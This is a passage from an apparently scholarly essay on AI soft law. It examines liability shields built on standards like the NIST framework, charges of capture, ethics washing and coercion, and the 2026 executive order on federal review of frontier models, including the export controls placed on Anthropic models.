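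By July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group. Marchant had seen the difficulty in 2021, when he wrote that guidelines work best if every company has a reason to follow them, but that AI would require some guidelines that hurt profits.

### Enforcement by other people

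Marchant's answer is to find people other than regulators who can give companies reasons to comply. *Soft law 2.0*, also the title of a law-review article by Marchant and Gutierrez (2023), is a plan to build incentives and ways of checking compliance into every program from the start. A company might comply to get insurance or a grant, publish in a leading journal, earn a certificate that customers trust, or keep legislators from acting.

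Suppose a company sells software that tells emergency departments which patients to see first. The company says on its website that it follows the NIST framework and tests every update before release. It then ships an untested update that puts a man having a heart attack at the back of the queue. He survives with lasting damage. Several people and organisations can hold the company responsible.

- **The insurer** can demand test records before it renews the company's liability cover, and can raise the price or refuse. This depends on insurers knowing what to ask for. Marchant describes it as a powerful incentive but names no AI company that has lost its cover this way.
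- **A funder** that made the standard a condition of a research grant can withhold the next one. A company that lives on sales will hardly notice.
- **The hospital** can cancel or sue if its contract repeated the promise about testing. The norm is then binding on this company, though only because a customer insisted.
- **The Federal Trade Commission** can treat the statement on the website as deceptive. It doesn't have to prove that skipping the tests was dangerous, only that the claim misled customers about something that mattered to them. Thierer reports that the agency has pursued hundreds of privacy and data-security cases under its consumer-protection powers. Many end in consent decrees, which are settlements that the agency can enforce.
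- **The patient** can sue for negligence. He must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure injured him. The NIST framework helps him show what a careful company would have done.

The negligence suit is the most important of these because it doesn't depend on a promise. If the company had never mentioned NIST, the FTC would have no false statement to attack, but the patient could still cite the framework in court. Fryc notes that American courts often treat industry standards as strong but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that courts ask what practice is reasonable, not merely what is common. The framework might therefore count against a company even if most of its competitors also ignored it. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, argue that the policy debate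 has largely missed this use of standards because it focuses on regulatory compliance.

Deception law also encourages vagueness. It punishes companies for breaking specific promises, so a cautious lawyer will advise vague ones, and Stelling and colleagues found plenty of those. Most of these pressures also take effect after somebody has been hurt. That suits the triage software fairly well but a catastrophe badly, since the damage could exceed what the company or its insurer could pay.

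### Liability shields

If failure to follow a standard can help a plaintiff, following it might protect a defendant. Marchant first made this argument about self-driving cars, in a paper called *Swords and Shields*. According to a summary in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, private standards will become the real baseline for lawsuits, serving as shields for manufacturers that comply and swords against those that don't.

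*Private Standards as Liability Shields* (Marchant and Buckwald, 2026) extends the shield to AI systems that conform to a comprehensive risk-management standard. They present it as a way for states to govern AI's risks while the federal government threatens to preempt the laws of states that regulate AI and restrict their funding. The shield doesn't require anyone to follow the standard, so it should be easier to defend against those threats than binding regulation.

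Some states already use standards in a similar way. A developer or deployer accused under Texas's AI act can defeat the claim by proving that it complied with the NIST framework or a comparable one. This affirmative defence wouldn't stop a lawsuit by the injured patient, because the state attorney general enforces the act. Colorado's 2024 act went further by requiring companies that deploy AI in important decisions to run a risk program in line with NIST, ISO 42001 or an equivalent. It also offered a defence. A state working group later proposed a rewrite that removed the references to outside standards. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont come closer to Marchant's idea, because they would protect companies from product-liability suits. Developers would have to test their systems and give the attorney general a data sheet that includes the results.

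Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, would have people check the company instead of relying on a document. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments license several competing private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary. A certified developer would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return it couldn't be sued in tort when customers misused its models. This protection is narrower than Marchant and Buckwald's in one respect, since the developer would remain answerable for its own defects. Developers might shop for the most lenient certifier, so Ball would have the government oversee the certifiers. That oversight requires some of the public expertise that the plan is meant to reduce the need for.

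All these schemes face the objection that a shield may reward paperwork. The NIST framework describes how to organise risk management but doesn't set a maximum error rate for triage software. The company in the example could have had excellent documents and still shipped the bad update. Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms* makes the related argument that SB 813, a California bill with a certification scheme like Ball's, would remove companies' main incentive to make products safe before release. This is a serious problem for Marchant, because voluntary standards get much of their force from companies' fear of lawsuits.

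The objection is strongest against a complete shield. Even without a statute, courts give companies some credit for meeting industry standards, but they make exceptions. Fryc cites punitive-damages cases that companies lost despite meeting the standard, one because the company knew of a remaining danger and neither warned about it nor fixed it. A statute could keep that exception. It could also treat compliance as creating a presumption in the company's favor, which the patient could rebut with evidence such as the missing test records. Companies would get less certainty, which is most of what they want from a shield, but they would still have an incentive to test.

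### When voluntary norms become duties

Soft law can also gain force by becoming hard law. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares a voluntary framework that did with one that didn't.

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance. Federal agencies already had security officials and inspectors who audited them annually, and in 2016 those audits began to follow the framework's categories. In 2017 a presidential order and a budget-office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it, and agencies that did poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Government contractors adopted the framework because they wanted the contracts. Ohio, Utah and other states then gave companies a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security matched the framework or a similar standard. The framework is still voluntary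 for most private companies.

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights had a more ambitious start. The Obama administration issued it in 2012 as a set of principles, said it wanted Congress to make them law, and produced a draft bill in 2015. Industry called the bill a burden on innovation, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws, and no member of Congress sponsored it.

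Liu's explanation is that the government could press its own agencies and suppliers on cybersecurity, but had no similar leverage over how Facebook handled personal data. Two cases can't prove this, especially since privacy was also the more divisive subject. But the explanation fits the console and journal examples, where the enforcers also controlled something valuable.

Liu thinks AI looks more like cybersecurity, because the federal government buys a lot of AI and companies want its business. That is true, but a buyer can use its purchasing power to enforce whatever it wants, even against a company's voluntary limits. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

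Legislatures can make promises binding more directly. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but Zhu points out that it need not list each commitment it changed. Developers that expect fines for breaking promises therefore have a reason to make fewer precise commitments, and the law makes it fairly easy to withdraw existing ones quietly.

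## Who controls soft law?

A developer that can rewrite its own safety framework controls the norm meant to restrain it. Critics of soft law object to this kind of control, but they often conflate three charges. Capture means companies decide the content of a norm meant to restrain them. Ethics washing means companies use a norm as publicity. Coercion means officials use a nominally voluntary norm to force companies to obey without due process.

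To show capture, a critic has to look at who took part in the drafting, who paid for it, and whether the text moved towards the companies' interests over other people's objections. A company is ethics washing if it signs a code, changes nothing and then cites the code to argue against a statute, even if independent experts wrote every word. To show coercion, a critic needs evidence that a company that declined to follow an optional norm was penalised or credibly threatened with a penalty, and had no published criteria to consult and no way to appeal.

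One charge can be true without the others. Large firms might write a standard that raises smaller rivals' costs and then follow it fully, which would be capture without ethics washing. The remedies can also conflict, because pressure from officials discourages ethics washing but makes coercion more likely.

### Who writes the norms

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that industry standards have a "democratic deficit". Their argument applies even if everyone involved acts in good faith. Technical expertise can't settle how much danger to people's health or to economic stability is worth accepting for a more efficient AI system. Democracies settle such trade-offs through laws and elections, whereas voters can't remove a standards committee.

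Legislators can pass a statute and still leave the value judgments to the same kind of committee. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask private European standards bodies to write the detailed technical standards, and a company that meets those standards counts as complying with the Act.

Hadfield and Clark would instead have the government set the outcome it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would compete for licences by showing that their methods achieve it, and companies would have to buy services from a licensed regulator. Dean Ball's certification scheme is similar but voluntary. Mueller and Yoo argue that AI's risks, unlike factory emissions, often can't be reduced to simple performance metrics. If they are right, the government may be unable to tell a good private regulator from a lenient one under Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

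Mueller and Yoo defend private standards, but they explain how companies can dominate a standards body that anyone may join. Large companies employ full-time standards specialists, who can answer every proposal and submit many of their own. A charity may have no one to spare for the meetings, and its staff may not notice when a technical choice favours a particular company.

Civil groups have lost influence in some soft-law bodies and stayed away from others. The Partnership on AI's members in 2019 included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union, but the digital-rights group Access Now left in October 2020, complaining that civil society had a shrinking role there. An earlier body, the International Council on Nanotechnology, got most of its money from industry members who paid $50,000 a year, and some civil groups were reluctant to take part. At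 ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, people often complain that the companies selling those names have too much influence.

These cases show distrust and weak influence, but in none of them did companies rewrite a particular norm over the objections of civil society groups, which would be better evidence of capture.

Reviewing his case studies, Thierer calls it an "uncomfortable reality" that two of the successful schemes needed "a certain amount of private market power". The video game ratings worked partly because the console makers enforced them, and the domain-name system may need a body as powerful as ICANN to run it. He also thinks that adding participants can make negotiations worse, and that frank bargaining may need some privacy. If Thierer is right, the conditions that make soft law effective also give a few companies control over it. This doesn't prove that they abuse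 that control, but defenders of soft law can't promise both strong private enforcement and an even spread of power among the participants.

### The Koch money

The Charles Koch Foundation, which supports many free-market causes, funded Arizona State's project on AI soft law. Gutierrez and colleagues disclose this in their introduction to the journal issue that came out of the project, but they don't explain whether the foundation helped choose topics or authors. Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley, two staff members of the Charles Koch Institute, wrote one of the articles. They proposed hard law for government use of facial recognition and soft law for commercial use. Someone who opposes business regulation could favor that division, and so could someone who worries mainly about the police.

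The project's funding is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them. Marchant was arguing in 2015, more than four years before the project's first workshop, that soft law would inevitably be part of governing new technologies. The project also produced some of the most damaging evidence against soft law, including its finding that most programs don't mention enforcement.

Funding can still influence a debate without changing scholars' minds. A foundation that dislikes regulation can give scholars who already favour alternatives more time to write and more workshops to attend. The same caution applies to the other side, since Hadfield and Clark listed affiliations with OpenAI and Anthropic on their paper criticising industry self-regulation.

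### Capture of binding rules

Thierer replies that companies capture binding rules too. A large firm can afford compliance staff that a small rival can't, so an expensive rule may protect the large firm from competition. Mueller and Yoo argue that large firms dominate the comment process when agencies write rules, and have lobbyists who can follow bills in all fifty states. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times more informal communications with the Environmental Protection Agency than public-interest groups did.

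This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a statute would remove corporate influence, but a weaker defence of private standards, because companies negotiate and adopt those themselves, while they can only lobby an agency. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that this may make corporate influence stronger in private standards.

In November 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the same charge of "regulatory capture" against a plan for binding law from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

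Sacks has a point about incentives, since Anthropic can afford the testing and a company trying to catch up might find it harder. But the rules would bind Anthropic too, and the waiting period would probably hurt the company with the strongest model most. To show capture, Sacks would need more specific evidence, such as a threshold that exempts Anthropic's products or a right for developers to pick their own evaluators. A company's support for a rule isn't enough, because its opposition would then be equally good evidence that the public needs the rule.

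### Open standards and an honest broker

Mueller and Yoo accept that private standards are vulnerable to capture but argue they are still better than the realistic alternatives. They borrow the economist Harold Demsetz's "nirvana fallacy", the mistake of rejecting a real institution because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. They also expect companies to restrain one another, because chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and application builders want different things.

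That restraint helps the public only when some company's interest happens to match the public's. Chip makers and model developers may both consider incident reporting a nuisance, even if they disagree about much else.

Their proposals for designing standards bodies are more convincing. A body could require consensus within each group of participants instead of among all participants together, pay for underrepresented groups to take part, and make participants disclose conflicts of interest. If every group had to agree, civil society groups could block a text they thought too weak, but industry could also block a strong one, and the process would lose some of the speed that makes soft law attractive.

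Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach would add a separate coordinator. They set out their Governance Coordinating Committee in Issues in Science and Technology's *Coordinating Technology Governance*, and Marchant adapted it to AI in 2019. The committee would:

- collect information about all the significant programs for governing AI in one place;
- look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions among them;
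- warn of new problems that no program covers;
- score programs on their metrics and on compliance with their stated goals;
- give interested parties a forum in which to meet and make recommendations;
- answer questions from journalists, scholars and the public as a trusted source;
- bring the relevant parties together to negotiate solutions to particular problems.

The scoring would help most with ethics washing, since an outsider could compare a program's promises with its results. But it would work only if companies let the committee see what they were doing, and the plan gives the committee no power to require it.

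Marchant and Wallach want the committee to be an "honest broker", but they leave open who would fund it, who would choose its members and staff, and whom it would answer to. In their 2015 article, they suggest legislation, a private foundation, or a mixture of public and industry money like that of the Health Effects Institute, which the Environmental Protection Agency and car makers jointly fund. They think industry funding alone would probably be a mistake, because of real or perceived conflicts of interest. A foundation would raise the same questions as the Koch grant. They suggest respected retired figures from industry, government, the military or universities as leaders, which might give the committee standing but wouldn't make it representative.

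The 2015 version's instructions are also biased toward soft law. The committee would have to look for soft-law solutions first, and could turn to legislation only if these proved impossible or insufficient. Marchant and Wallach suggest that it could press an industry to regulate itself by warning that the laws it would otherwise recommend would be more bureaucratic. That may be a useful bargaining tactic, but an advocate of binding rules would have good reason to doubt that such a broker was neutral.

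In 2015 Marchant and Wallach thought AI was a promising field for trying the idea because people hadn't yet settled into ideological positions. The quarrel between Amodei and Sacks suggests that a committee starting now would have a much harder job.

### Norms as publicity

Marchant concedes that companies sometimes use soft law for "whitewashing", to make a problem appear under control when it isn't. Governments can do it too. South Korea began work on a robot ethics charter in 2007, and by 2019 nobody had posted a final version online.

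There is some evidence that companies have used voluntary norms to argue against regulation. Hadfield and Clark quote Google's 2019 claim that self-regulation and co-regulation had been "largely successful at curbing inopportune AI use". The 2017 AI principles of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, are themselves soft law, and they include a commitment to promote voluntary, "industry-led" standards.

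Still, a company can oppose a statute and also follow its own code. A charge of ethics washing requires evidence that the code had little effect, and the record is mixed. Companies have weakened many of their safety frameworks, but Anthropic built better filters against requests for help with weapons because its policy required them. The term "ethics washing" is much more accurate for principles that nobody applied than for a promise that a company kept for two years and then withdrew.

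Mueller and Yoo think the threat of regulation will discourage empty promises. If companies expect officials to step in when voluntary standards fail, they have a reason to adopt serious ones. Mueller and Yoo therefore want the government to keep watching and to make the threat credible. This could work, but it also lets officials get compliance without writing a rule, which is the basis of the coercion charge.

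### "Nonbinding" guidance

In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices already in use, with the words "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" at the top of every page. Thierer observes that companies tend to follow such guidance anyway, to avoid "unwanted regulatory attention and aggressive agency action". He finds this most common where an old agency has broad powers over an industry.

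A device maker has other reasons to comply. It can learn from the guidance what security the agency considers adequate, and hospitals presumably prefer devices that hackers can't take over. So widespread compliance doesn't prove coercion. The better test is how officials treat a company that chooses a different but equally safe method. The guidance is still advice if they consider the method fairly, but it has become a rule without going through rulemaking if they delay the company's next product.

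The device maker can at least read what the FDA recommends and object to it in public, and its lawyers know which statutes the agency could use. Companies dealing with the federal government's review of frontier AI models have had much less information.

### Executive Order 14409

The review grew out of voluntary testing agreements between frontier developers and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Lawfare, the White House prepared an order in May 2026 that would have expanded this arrangement, mostly by adding coordination. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received them.

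Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had invited AI executives to the signing, then cancelled it after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sacks and others. President Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, with the period cut to 30 days. This is better evidence of capture than a civil group's resignation, because people from the industry lobbied against a text and it became weaker. But the change was fairly small, and nobody outside the White House knows how much of it the lobbying caused.

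The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers this the most important clause. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the clause as a sign that the administration still had little appetite for regulation. Liu later called the order "a textbook example of soft law", and it met Marchant's definition.

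On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, which was then days old. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. By late June OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The essay says the two cases confirm that the order had really set up an involuntary licensing system.

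Others agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only". That October, Conner (2026) also described the result as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare. The complaint isn't merely partisan, since the Center for American Progress is liberal and the Foundation for American Innovation leans right.

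Agencies had until August to write the framework, so Anthropic couldn't have refused to follow it on 12 June. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show the government punishing a company for declining a voluntary review, but it does show what the government could do to a company whose model it didn't want released. After that, any developer invited to submit a model would have had reason to think refusing was risky. OpenAI's case fits the coercion charge better, because the government made a request and the company complied, but OpenAI may also have shared the government's security concerns.

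The administration used hard law to stop Anthropic's models. Congress had given the Commerce Department authority over exports and exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally provides for public notice, comment and court review. Anyone who objects to what happened in June should therefore object to the breadth of the export-control statute as well as the vagueness of the order. The two are worse together because the order let the administration say it had no licensing system, while export controls let it block a release without meeting the requirements a licensing statute would probably impose.

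Secrecy makes the problem worse. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to enforce its request for information. In October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the real motive for the June ban was the administration's feud with Anthropic over military use of its models. That is speculation, but without published criteria Anthropic can't show that the government treated it differently from its competitors, and the government can't easily rebut the charge.

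Thierer saw part of this coming. On the day of the signing he called the order a win for "the military-industrial complex" and attacked its "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". He also warned that such open-ended orders could give officials control over other aspects of AI, including content. His warning about voluntarism looked right within two weeks. But he counts agency guidance and informal consultations as soft law, so his account now needs a way to tell acceptable government pressure from the kind he condemns. A sensible minimum would be to publish what officials ask of companies and to state a limit on what they may do to a company that refuses.

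By the end of June, some in the technology industry were longing for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) describes a modest alternative, a national registry. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how large their most advanced models were, what data they had used, which tests they had run and what risks they knew about, but they wouldn't have to pass any test. Commercial customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, and the government could suspend a registration if it discovered a serious danger. Such a statute would put the duty to disclose in writing, but Congress would also have to specify the grounds for suspension and give developers a way to appeal. Otherwise, officials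 would have much the same discretion that they used in June.
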